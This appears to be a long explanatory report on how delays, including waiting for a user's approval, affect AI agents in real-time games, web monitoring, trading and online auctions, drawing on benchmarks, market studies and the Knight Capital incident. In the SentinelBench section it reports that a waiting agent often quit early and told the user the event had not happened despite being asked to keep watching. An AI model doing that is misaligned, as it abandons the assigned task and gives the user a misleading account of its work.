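
Speed alone did not ensure a high score. The fastest model in the comparison answered in a quarter of a second and scored 7.42. The highest-scoring model took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62, which is still low. Jev did worse when games ran live than when they were paused in every type of game except one, in which the player flaps a bird's wings to steer it between pipes. Pan and colleagues suggest that this game may be more forgiving because the agent submits a schedule of several flaps in advance.

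The scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. In both years, extra reasoning helped little or did harm when the task continued while the agent reasoned. The bigger change is that newer agents can do more of their thinking before they have to act.

### Thinking ahead of the moment

Aggarwal and Welleck repeated their test and allowed Astra to write and run programs. Its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. On the twins, which do not need quick reactions, it rose only from 66% to 74%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from speed. In the keyboard game, Astra was as slow as before, but before the key had to be clicked it had written a script that searched each screenshot for the right key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

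Even with scripts, Astra scored far below the 75% it reached with the games paused. Scripts are hard to write when a program can't reliably pick out the relevant part of the image, or when the agent can't predict what it will need to do. Weaker models also gained less from scripts; GPT-6 Luna went from 1% to 5%. In 2025, Wen and colleagues had DeepSeek's R1 model write programs to play their games. The programs helped in the road-crossing game, which has a simple solution, but did worse than ordinary plans in Snake and in the kitchen game, where the player has to predict what a partner will do.

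Pan and colleagues used written instructions instead of scripts. They let Jev play at full speed and had GPT-6.1-sol act as its teacher between games. The teacher studied Jev's failures, went back to saved positions with the clock stopped and tried other moves. It then wrote short rules, such as one telling Mario to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev tested the rules at full speed, and the researchers adopted them only if its score rose on a separate set of tasks.

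After two rounds, Jev's average on new tasks had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The teacher took no part in those games, so its 19-second responses didn't delay Jev. The whole process cost about $24 in fees for the two models.

Practice was essential. When the teacher wrote rules from Jev's failures without trying anything out, Jev scored 13.08 after one round, slightly less than with no new rules. When both teacher and student practiced, it scored 19.35. The finished rules also helped three other models on average, although one got worse at two of the games.

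The same principle applies to a booking. Before a table becomes free, the agent can log in, confirm which branch the user means, read the cancellation terms and fill in the names. Suppose this takes P seconds. Once a table appears, the agent still has to check the time and submit the form, which takes R seconds, and the user's approval takes H seconds. Preparing in advance therefore reduces the time between the table appearing and the booking from P + R + H seconds to R + H.

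This kind of preparation does not shorten H, which was 18 minutes in the earlier example. But the user can also decide early by giving the agent advance authority, which is permission granted before the window opens, with limits such as "any table for four on Friday between 19:00 and 20:00, with no deposit". Like a script, advance authority covers only what somebody foresaw. If the restaurant asks for a deposit after all, the agent has to go back to the user.

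Pan and colleagues warn that a fast agent may apply a harmful instruction repeatedly before anybody can step in. A user who gives an agent authority in advance therefore has to catch any error in the instructions before the agent starts.

### Training models to act in time

Unlike scripts and instructions, training changes the model itself. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide when to stop thinking. They changed the usual training in three ways: the game kept moving while the model reasoned, the model received new views of the game as it reasoned, and the time between moves started long and became shorter as training went on.

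They compared this with ordinary training, in which the game waits, and with a fixed limit that forces the model to act before every move of the game. The next table gives results for a version of Frogger that none of the models had trained on. The player has to cross a road and return without being hit by a car:

| Training | Games won with 400 tokens per move | Games won with 50 tokens per move | Lost through delay at 50 tokens | Lost through a wrong move at 50 tokens |
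|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 49.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on thinking | 97.2% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Real-time training | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on a game that paused while it thought never made a wrong move, but at the fastest speed a car hit it every time while it was thinking. The fixed limit on thinking prevented this but led to bad decisions because the model had to act before it had thought enough, as with Friday's five-minute time-out. The model trained in real time lost some games by thinking too long and others by deciding badly, but it won far more overall. The fixed limit was slightly better when there was plenty of time.

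Schneider and colleagues tested one model with 4 billion parameters in two simple games and measured time in tokens. Their training also requires controlling the speed of the environment, which nobody can do with a real booking site or market. A developer could train a model on simulated sites, but these results do not show how well the skill would transfer to real ones.

### Watching for the right moment

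An agent trying to book a cancelled restaurant table may have to watch a website for hours before it can act. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of waiting with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service, a share-trading site and a jobs network. Emails arrive and prices move on a set schedule, whatever the agent does. One task requires the agent to watch a jobs page, apply if a new post mentions a certain piece of software, and tell the user. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end.

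OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had one of two ways to wait. With the first, it could sleep for a number of seconds and then look at the page again. With the second, a simple program checked the page's text every second and called the model only when the text had changed.

| | Sleep and look again | Wait for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of up to 10 minutes: passed | 68% | 75% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
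| Median reaction time | 42 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Tasks of up to 40 minutes: passed | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

Waiting for a change used much less computation, because the model was idle most of the time. The sleeping agent often gave up early and reported that the event had not happened, although the user had asked it to keep watching. When it succeeded, it reacted a little sooner. The reaction times leave out failed tasks, so they make both agents look more dependable than they were.

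The cheaper method passed 50% of the shorter tasks in which the agent had to open messages or pages to find what it was looking for, compared with 60% for the sleeping agent. This weakness matters for bookings because many restaurant websites show free tables only after a search, so an agent that just watches the page for changes could miss them.

In most of these tasks, the event leaves a lasting trace, so an agent that is a minute late can still succeed. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues acknowledge in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, a summary on Microsoft's website, that they have not yet covered tasks in which the opportunity soon passes, such as buying a share if its price dips below $500. A reaction time of 40 or 50 seconds would do the most harm in those tasks. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the newest models, and its successors may react faster.

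### From computation to holds

The delay in all these tests comes from computation, and none of them includes a person who can cancel an action. But what happens in a game depends on its state when the action takes effect, whatever made the action late. If a hold had made the left turn in Snake 824 milliseconds late, the snake would have died the same way. The tests therefore support the right-hand side of the break-even rule, where a correct action loses value with time.

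Extra reasoning, like a hold for a user's check, takes time to improve a decision. In these tests, that time was useful when the task paused while the model reasoned, but mostly wasted when the task kept going. The same is probably true of a user's check, although the user may know things the model couldn't work out by reasoning, such as that a friend has cancelled.

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest parallel to supervision. It tests teams of agents in a multiplayer shooting game that keeps running while they compute their moves. It reports that central control can improve cooperation between the agents, but that the added latency can cancel out the benefit. The controller is another model, which answers much sooner than a person in a meeting would.

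The sizes of these effects do not carry over to other tasks, so the drop from 75% to 9% does not estimate how much harm a single hold would do. A 19-second response is ruinous in Mario but makes no difference to a bid in an auction that closes tomorrow. A game also requires hundreds of decisions, and each late one can leave the player in a worse position for the next, whereas a booking may need only one approval.

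Suppose again that a free table has a 50% chance of being taken in any five minutes. If an agent needs 50 seconds to notice the table and message the user, there is an 11% chance that the table is gone by then. If the user takes another 18 minutes to approve, the chance rises to 93%. A model that reacted instantly would reduce that only to 92%. Without the wait for approval, the faster model would remove nearly all of the risk, so the wait cancels more of the benefit of an agent's speed as models improve.

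The tests provide no evidence about the left side of the rule, the loss that a hold prevents. Researchers could measure both sides by adding simulated users to a benchmark such as Gaia2. These users would reply after a minute, ten minutes or an hour and catch only some of the agent's mistakes. The results would still depend on how quickly and carefully real people reply, which researchers would have to learn from studies of people.

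## What trading records show about late orders

Exchanges record when orders arrive and at what prices they trade, so researchers can estimate how much money a delay costs. Most of these records cover orders placed by people and conventional software, but they show how quickly the value of an order can change.

A share on an exchange has two prices. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. The spread is the gap between them. A market order trades immediately at the best price available, so a buyer pays the ask and a seller receives the bid. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, such as "buy 10 shares at $95 or less". If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits at the exchange until somebody does or the trader cancels it.

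A late order can lose money because the price moves before it arrives or because a faster trader takes the offer first. If every trader were equally late, prices would still move, but nobody would lose an offer to a faster trader.

### When the price moves

*The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading* (Moallemi and Sağlam, 2013) models an investor who has to sell one share within a few seconds. The investor can sell immediately at the bid, or place a limit order at a higher price and hope that a buyer in a hurry accepts it. Such buyers arrive at random and will pay up to one spread above the bid. Without latency, the best strategy is to keep a limit order one spread above the bid, adjust it whenever the bid changes, and sell at the bid if time runs out.

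With latency, each change reaches the exchange late. If the investor still asks for a full spread above the bid, there is a 50% chance that the bid will have fallen by the time the order arrives, which makes the order too expensive for the next buyer. The investor therefore asks for a little less. The latency cost is the fraction of the expected gain from selling patiently that the investor loses because of the delay. For short delays it is approximately

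latency cost = (σ√Δt ÷ δ) × √ln(δ² ÷ (2πσ²Δt))

where

- Δt is the delay,
- σ is the volatility, which measures how much the price typically changes in one unit of time,
- δ is the spread,
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The term σ√Δt is the typical price change during the delay. The cost of a delay depends on how large this change is compared with the spread, so it is higher when the price is volatile or the spread is narrow.

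Moallemi and Sağlam apply this formula to Goldman Sachs shares on 4 January 2010, when the average spread was $0.058 and the volatility was $1.92 a day. A trading day has 23,400 seconds, so σ for one second is $1.92 ÷ √23,400, or about $0.01255. In half a second, which is about as fast as a person can react to a price, the typical change is $0.0089, or 15.3% of the spread. The second part of the formula is 1.38, so the latency cost is 0.153 × 1.38, or about 21% of the spread, which is roughly one cent per share. With a delay of 5 milliseconds, the formula gives about 4%.

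A cent per share matters to large funds because their other trading costs are also very small. It mattered much less to private investors, who at the time might pay ten cents per share in brokerage fees.

The formula works only for very short delays. In the Goldman Sachs example, the calculated cost rises to 24% at 1.25 seconds, then falls to zero at 3.4 seconds, even though a longer delay can't cost less. Beyond that point, the formula requires the square root of a negative number, so it can't give the cost of waiting for a person's approval, which nearly always takes longer than three seconds.

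The typical price change is still a rough guide. At the same volatility, it is about 10 cents after one minute and 41 cents, or seven times the spread, after 18 minutes. But the price is as likely to move in the investor's favour as against them. In this model, an investor who is willing to sell at whatever the bid is at the time loses nothing on average by waiting, although the result becomes less certain.

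Delays matter more for orders with a strict price limit. Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt (2021), in *The Shadow Price of Latency*, studied two traders who exchanged dollars and yen on LMAX, an electronic currency exchange, between December 2016 and March 2017. The traders aimed for the price they had just seen, and the exchange cancelled whatever it could not fill immediately within the limit. Because prices often changed before the orders arrived, the traders completed only about 80% to 90% of them.

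If the traders had retried the missed trades 100 milliseconds later, they would have paid about three ticks more on average. A tick was one thousandth of a yen, so buying a million dollars would have cost about 3,000 yen more. Most of the loss occurred within the first 20 milliseconds. These figures overstate the cost of latency across all orders, because they cover only the cases in which the price moved against the trader. When it moved in the trader's favor, the exchange filled the order at a better price than the trader had seen.

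Cartea and Sánchez-Betancourt calculated that both traders could have completed 99% of their orders by setting looser limits. This would have cost one trader an extra 1.76 ticks and the other 1.24 on the trades they would otherwise have missed. Retrying those trades 100 milliseconds later would have cost them 2.58 and 2.75 ticks. A looser limit usually costs nothing if the price has not changed, because the exchange still fills the order at the best price available. One of the traders would have done better by loosening limits than by paying for faster equipment.

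The same method makes a hold less harmful. If the user approves a purchase "at up to $101" when the price is $100, the agent can still buy after a small rise. If they approve it at exactly $100, the agent may have to ask again, and the price may change again while it waits.

### When a faster trader arrives first

Suppose the price of a contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, suddenly rises in Chicago. Funds in New York that track the same index are now worth more, but some sellers are briefly still offering them at the old price. Everyone can see the price change in Chicago, so the profit goes to the trader who reaches the New York exchange first and buys before the sellers withdraw their offers. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

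These races are hard to find in ordinary market data, which records the winner's trade but not the failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British shares over 43 trading days in 2015. These included the exchange's replies to traders who tried to accept an offer that was already gone, or to cancel one that somebody had already taken. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and one failed, and they acted so close together that the second could not have been reacting to the first.

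The 100 largest shares averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly later than the losing one, because the exchange's computers take slightly different times to process each message. For an average share, the day's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds but accounted for 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

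The average race was worth only about £2. From these results, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage is worth about $5 billion a year on stock markets worldwide. Their estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading in one country, so it is much less certain than the London results. They think the cost is too small for ordinary households saving for retirement to worry about, but it matters to large investors.

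### The arms race and deliberate delays

A trader in a race gains nothing from being fast if the others are faster. In 2010, Spread Networks completed a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut a message's round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds, but faster microwave links soon made it obsolete.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that investment in speed did not eliminate the profits from price gaps between the Chicago contract and a New York fund that track the S&P 500. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per unit traded stayed about the same. All the firms would be better off if none paid for extra speed, but each has a reason to pay regardless of what the others do. Investors ultimately bear the cost, because traders who offer to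 buy and sell widen their spreads to cover what they lose to faster rivals.

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as one second, and then match them all at a single price. Orders that arrived earlier within that second would have no advantage. A trader who is one millisecond faster would benefit only if news came so late in the second that the faster order made the auction and the slower one missed it. The advantage would therefore be worth one thousandth as much as in continuous trading. Traders who all receive the news in time would have to compete on price.

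One-second batches would not help much with a hold, because an agent that waits 18 minutes for approval would miss more than a thousand auctions. Some older proposals called for only about three auctions a day, which would give people time to answer, but Budish and colleagues worry that such a large change could have unintended consequences.

Batch auctions also delay the effect of new information on prices. Taiwan's stock exchange replaced them with continuous trading in 2020. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that this made small and medium-sized companies' shares easier to trade and their prices more accurate. But faster traders received more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

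Some exchanges instead use a fixed delay, or speed bump. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable that slows them by 350 microseconds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2016) approved IEX as a national exchange and issued guidance on small delays of this kind. In September 2025, it also approved the same delay for IEX's new options market. The SEC says this gives IEX time to get an accurate view of the market before it processes an order, which helps protect some traders from having to trade at out-of-date prices.

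Citadel Securities, a trading firm, challenged the SEC's approval of a new options exchange in court and lost in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). The SEC had acknowledged that the exchange's delay would benefit some traders more than others.

A speed bump is far too short for a person to check anything. It also slows all incoming orders equally, so none falls behind the others. If only one user's agent has to wait for approval, that user's orders fall behind everyone else's.

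### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million because its automated system kept sending unwanted orders for 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth, which still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This program had once counted the shares it traded so that it could stop when a customer's order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disabled the count. That morning, 212 small customer orders started the old program, which then made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

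Knight's staff could have noticed the fault earlier. Between 8:01 and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that referred to an error in the old program. But Knight had not designed these emails as warnings, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, the engineers tried to fix the system while it was still sending orders. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers repeat the fault. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it.

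The system lost about $10 million for each minute it ran, so stopping it a few minutes earlier could have saved tens of millions. People could not have approved the trades one by one, because the system was making about 1,500 every second. Checking the software before its first use would have been much more practical. The SEC suggests that a simple check by a second person could have revealed the missing software. An automatic stop at the account limit would also have ended the trading before anyone understood the problem.

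Under the break-even rule, the hour and a half before trading opened would count for very little because Knight's staff generally did not read the emails. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had inadequate safeguards (SEC, 2013).

Automatic stops are also important for AI agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that by September 2026 the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents could trade. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that could halt trading without waiting for the language model. They also simulated a market with 400 agents, all of which sold their entire holdings after reading one fake headline. The market crashed in every run, and the trading pause that American exchanges use never started. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside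 the model prevented the crash.

These safeguards delay an order only when trading looks abnormal. They cost much less on an ordinary day than a rule that makes every order wait for a person, though they may miss a single mistaken purchase too small to look unusual.

### What a hold costs a trading agent

Language models are much too slow to win the races that Aquilina and colleagues found. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, reports that even light models take hundreds of milliseconds to respond. At 300 milliseconds, a response takes 30,000 times as long as a winning margin of 10 microseconds. Wang and Saxena mention a widely used academic design that needs more than four minutes for one decision. Removing a hold would not help these agents win, because the race would be over long before the model finished its answer.

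An agent could write a conventional trading program in advance, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote scripts for video games. The program would have to compete with those of specialist firms, which build some of theirs directly into hardware and keep their computers close to the exchange.

In practice, trading agents tend to work much more slowly. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two groups of agents. The first was 3,505 accounts that traded cryptocurrencies with users' money for 21 days and made decisions roughly every five minutes. The second traded contracts whose value follows the price of cryptocurrencies and other assets. Its agents made decisions at intervals of 15 minutes to four hours, and most used pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move.

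If an agent can't predict prices, buying later is no worse on average than buying now, so the delay from a hold costs almost nothing. The hold might even save money if the user cancels some of the trades. In one week of August 2026, only 15% of the active agents in the second group made a profit.

Holding a small trade in a popular share so that the agent can ask first may not protect the user much either. Suppose an agent spends about $5,000 on 30 shares of the wrong large company. With the Goldman Sachs spread from the earlier example, selling them again would cost 30 × $0.058 = $1.74, plus or minus any change in the price. Large mistakes are harder to undo. In 37 of the stocks that Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by more than 10%, and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

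Delay matters more when an order depends on news. Within 20 seconds of a company publishing unexpectedly good results, an agent might read them and decide to buy. Traders with faster software will already have acted, but the price may keep rising as other investors read the report. If it rises by another 1% while the agent waits for approval, a $5,000 order loses $50 of its expected profit. The agent gains nothing from hurrying if the price finished rising in the first second.

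Simulations suggest that slower execution can reduce trading returns. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), tighter latency limits cut agents' average return from 42.3% to 33.0% and the share of their orders that were filled from 87.6% to 72.2%. These results, like those of Kang and colleagues' trading test, depend on the simulator's rules about late orders. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) notes that studies of trading agents rarely report whether their rankings would hold under different assumptions about when and how orders trade. The simulated trades recorded by Barton and colleagues do not show how delays affect returns, because their system always filled orders at the current price.

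A hold can also do harm when an agent needs to get out of a losing trade. The second group of agents in Barton and colleagues' study typically chose positions worth five times the money behind them. If such a position loses too much, the trading platform forcibly closes it. The platform did this to only 3.2% of the positions, but those positions accounted for 74% of the total losses on losing trades. If an agent decides to sell but waits for its user, the platform may close the position first, at a worse price.

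Users could therefore require approval for new positions but let the agent reduce existing ones immediately. An agent misled by a fake headline could still sell everything, as the simulated agents did.

### Limit orders as advance instructions

A user can often make the decision before speed matters. Suppose an agent suggests on Sunday evening that its user buy ten shares if the price falls from $100 to $95. The user thinks it over and agrees, and the agent places a limit order when the market opens on Monday. At 14:10, the price reaches $95 and the order executes, although the user is in a meeting and the agent is not running.

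The user can still cancel the order at any time before it trades. This gives them several hours to catch a mistake, as a long hold would, but adds no delay once the price falls to $95. If several buyers have orders at the same price, exchanges usually fill the oldest first, so a slow agent that places its order in the morning can buy before a much faster trader who arrives in the afternoon.

The order can become out of date while it waits. If the company announces at noon that its main product is unsafe, its shares may then be worth only $80. A fast trader can sell ten shares to the user for $95 before the user has read the news. The agent last checked the company in the morning, so the action age is several hours, even though the exchange acted immediately. Aquilina and colleagues found that 58% of the volume taken in races came from waiting orders placed by traders outside the six firms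 that won most often.

Users can reduce this risk by keeping orders small, setting an expiry time and telling the agent to cancel them before scheduled announcements. A limit order may also never trade. If the limit is $95 and the lowest price of the day is $95.10, the user misses the purchase by ten cents, so a slightly higher limit may be worth setting from the start.

Advance instructions also help with selling. In the second group of agents studied by Barton and colleagues, 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but about half of those still ended in a loss. The researchers calculated that fixed exit rules set in advance would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position. Some agents may have missed good moments to sell because they checked prices only at intervals, while others may have seen a gain and decided to wait for more.

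An ordinary limit order depends only on the price. It cannot be made conditional on a company's results being good, because someone has to read the results first. For that kind of trade, the user would have to authorize the agent in advance to judge the news and trade on it, up to a maximum price and amount. The broker's system should enforce both limits so they still hold if the model makes a mistake.

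## What auction data and experiments show about late bids

Online auctions let buyers give an instruction much like a limit order. In eBay's proxy bidding, a bidder enters the most they are willing to pay, and the site bids for them, only as high as needed to keep them ahead. The bidder with the highest maximum wins but pays the second-highest maximum plus a small increment, which is why economists call this a second-price auction. According to *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026), such auctions typically last three, seven or ten days and close at a fixed time.

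### Why an early bid can be enough

Suppose a used camera is worth $100 to a user and the bid increment is $1. On Monday, the user enters a maximum of $100. The highest rival has entered $60, so the price goes to $61. On Thursday, another rival enters $80, and the price goes to $81 with the user still ahead. Two seconds before the auction closes on Sunday, a third rival enters $90. The site immediately raises the user's bid to $91, and the user wins the camera at that price.

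The user has done nothing since Monday, and reacting faster would not have helped. If the third rival had entered $105, the user would have lost, but only because the price would have exceeded what the camera was worth to them. Arriving first brings almost no advantage, as in the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues propose for stock exchanges.

eBay has long advised people to bid this way. Many of them instead wait until the last moments, a practice known as sniping, and this can pay if rivals respond to early bids. Suppose the user's only rival would pay up to $90 for the camera but starts at $50 and bids again whenever somebody overtakes them. If the user enters $100 on Monday, the rival keeps going up to $90 and the user pays $91, a gain of $9. If the user bids five seconds before the close, the rival has no time to respond. The user pays $51 and gains $49. Even if one late bid in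 five failed to arrive, the average gain would be 0.8 × $49 = $39.20.

If the rival had entered $90 at the start, the user would pay $91 whether they bid early or late, and waiting would only add a risk of missing the auction. The benefit of sniping therefore depends on rivals raising their bids bit by bit.

### eBay's fixed close and Amazon's extensions

Amazon used to run similar auctions, but a bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 240 auctions on each site that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. Half were for computer equipment and half for antiques, and they attracted 2,279 bidders in total.

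| | eBay, computers | eBay, antiques | Amazon, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions whose last bid came in the final five minutes | 40% | 59% | about 3% |
| Bidders whose last bid came in the final five minutes | 9% | 16% | about 1% |

In the final minute, 89 of the eBay auctions received a bid, compared with one of Amazon's. For Amazon, the researchers counted back from when the auction would have closed without that bid. Experienced bidders tended to bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon, so people seem to have learned to time their bids to suit each site's rule.

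Antiques may have attracted more late bids because an expert's bid reveals information. One eBay bidder told Roth and Ockenfels that when known experts bid, they authenticate the piece for free and invite others to compete for it.

Bidders who waited until the last minute risked failing to bid in time. In a survey of 368 people who had successfully bid in the last minute of an eBay auction, a fifth replied. Of these, 86% had at least once started a bid that arrived after the close, and about 90% had sometimes planned to bid late but been unavailable when the time came. The median estimate for how often each problem occurred was 10% of the time. Software was more reliable, but eSnipe, a service that places late bids for its users, still reported that 4.5% of its bids failed in September 2000.

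The second problem resembles what happens when an agent waits for approval. The bidder knew what they wanted and how much they would pay, but they were somewhere else when it was time to bid.

### A laboratory test of the ending rules

eBay and Amazon also differed in size and probably in who used them, so the closing rule might not explain the whole gap. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, tested the rule by itself. They assigned people at random to different kinds of auction, always with two bidders, and told each bidder privately what the item was worth to them, between $6 and $10. The winner kept the difference between that value and the price.

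Each auction had an early stage, in which bidders always had time to respond to each other, and a late stage with one last chance to bid. In two versions, the auction ended after the late stage. Late bids had an 80% chance of arriving in one of these and always arrived in the other. In the third version, modeled on Amazon's auctions, late bids also had an 80% chance of arriving, but any that arrived reopened the early stage.

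About 40% of bidders bid late at first in each of the three versions. By the eighteenth auction, the share had fallen to about 10% under the Amazon rule. Under the fixed close, it had risen to 50% when late bids were unreliable and to 80% when they were reliable.

Ariely and colleagues conclude that much of the sniping was a response to rivals who kept raising their bids. Another theory is that bidders silently cooperate by all waiting, so that some bids fail and the winner pays less. That can work only if late bids sometimes fail, but the last figure shows that people sniped more when none did.

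Failed bids also sent some items to bidders who valued them less. Among experienced bidders in auctions with a fixed closing time, the person who valued the item more won 98% of the time when late bids always arrived and 88% of the time when a fifth of them failed. A hold that outlasts an auction would have the same effect. However, the researchers warn against applying their efficiency figures to real sites, where there are usually more bidders and late bids may be more reliable.

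### How much sniping gains

The camera example has only one rival, who behaves in the way that makes sniping look most profitable. Ely and Hossain (2006), in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, measured the gain from sniping on eBay. In August and September 2004, they bid in 566 auctions for new film DVDs. They decided beforehand what each DVD was worth to them and bid that amount once, either on the auction's first day or in its last five seconds.

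| | Bid on the first day | Bid in the last five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions | 294 | 272 |
| Won | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| Average number of rivals who bid | 2.48 | 3.90 |
| Average gain per auction, counting losses as zero | $1.25 | $1.41 |

After adjusting for differences between the auctions, Ely and Hossain estimated the benefit of sniping at about 18 cents, or just over 1% of what the average DVD was worth to them. Whether this is statistically significant depends on how they calculate the margin of error. In the article they eventually published (2009), they also call the improvement small. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring the Benefits to Sniping on eBay* (2004), Gray and Reiley used pairs of identical items from the same seller and found a small benefit that could have been due to chance.

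The gain from bidding late was small because bidding early also had an advantage. An early bid provoked some rivals into raising theirs, but it deterred others, who could easily find another copy of the same DVD. An early bid on a rare antique might not deter rivals in this way, so these results may not apply to unusual items.

The average gains from sniping, $1.41 and $1.25, are so small that it stops being worthwhile if waiting adds more than an 11% chance of missing the auction. The people in the eBay survey might lose about a fifth of their late bids, so they would have done better to bid early on these DVDs. The sniping service that Ely and Hossain used failed only twice in 272 attempts.

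Sniping also reduced sellers' revenue in the DVD auctions, by more than 30 cents on average. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015), in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, found that new eBay buyers were between 4% and 18% less likely to come back after losing to a last-moment bid they would have been willing to beat.

### Putting a bid on hold

Suppose an agent is leading an auction when a rival overtakes it three minutes before the close. The agent needs approval to bid again. With the reply times of the Electric Elves users, and again assuming a constant chance of a reply, these are the chances of getting an answer before the auction ends:

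| Average reply time | Fixed close, 3 minutes left | Extending close, 10 minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (at a desk) | 45% | 86% |
| 1 hour (on a handheld device) | 5% | 15% |

Under the fixed close, an answer after three minutes is too late. The extending close helps a user who is at their desk much more than one who is out. It also depends on other people's bids. If the agent is still waiting for permission to make its first bid, that pending bid does not extend the auction, which may close on schedule.

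Asking before every increase also makes the agent behave like the bidders whom snipers exploit. Suppose the user would pay $100 for the camera but has so far approved only $60. A sniper bids $70 in the last five seconds and gets the camera for $61. If the agent had entered a maximum of $100, the user would have won the camera for $71, a gain of $29. The user loses that gain because the agent asks for approval one increase at a time, even if they answer every message within a minute.

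It is much better for the agent to ask once, early, for the highest price the user would accept. With this advance authority, the agent can enter the maximum immediately, so that nobody needs to react later. Or it can schedule the bid for the last few seconds, which gives the user several days to cancel. Scheduling creates a very long hold, but the delay does almost no harm provided that the software sends the bid on time. The user can also buy the same item elsewhere in the meantime.

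An auction site could remove the risk of a bid arriving late by accepting bids early and hiding each one until a time the bidder chose. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (Kuhle, 2019) proposes this type of order for stock exchanges.

Being able to cancel matters more in an auction than in many other purchases, because a bid may commit the bidder to buy if they win. Where a site makes bids hard to withdraw, the user may be stuck with a mistake as soon as the agent submits it, even if the auction has six days left. The second-price rule gives some protection against a maximum that is too high. If the agent enters $1,000 instead of $100 and the best rival stops at $80, the user pays $81. But if a rival goes up to $300, the user pays $301 for a camera worth $100 to them. The rule gives no protection if the agent bids on the wrong camera.

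### Language models as bidders

The eBay and DVD auctions took place more than twenty years ago, and no bidder in them was waiting for another person's permission. We also can't infer from them how bidders will behave when many of their rivals are agents. If those agents enter their true maximum at the start, sniping will gain nothing. If they raise their bids step by step but respond within two seconds, they will have time to answer a bid placed five seconds before the close.

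Language models seem to respond to closing rules in the same direction as people. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o bid against each other in simulated eBay-style auctions. With a fixed close, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions, compared with 2 of 30 when late bids extended the auction.

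These auctions advanced in periods, and each model could take as long as it needed to answer. They show that GPT-4o tended to choose late bids, but they don't show whether it could place one with five seconds left. Aggarwal and Welleck's much newer agents often needed more than ten seconds to choose one action, so an agent would probably have to schedule such a bid in advance.

The models' mistakes differed from people's. In a simple second-price auction, the best bid is the item's true value to the bidder, and people tend to bid more than that. When GPT-4o's bid was off by more than 2%, it was too low 81% of the time. An agent that bids this way will rarely overpay but will lose some items its user would gladly have bought. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the true value. It still made substantial errors when the item had the same uncertain value for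 everybody, as an antique might for dealers who plan to resell it.

Other tests also found large differences between models. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its true value in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in one. An early run had made Scout look worse because a software bug recorded the first number in its answer as its bid, even when that number only marked the first step of its reasoning. A user asked to approve a $1 bid for a $90 item would probably have noticed the error.

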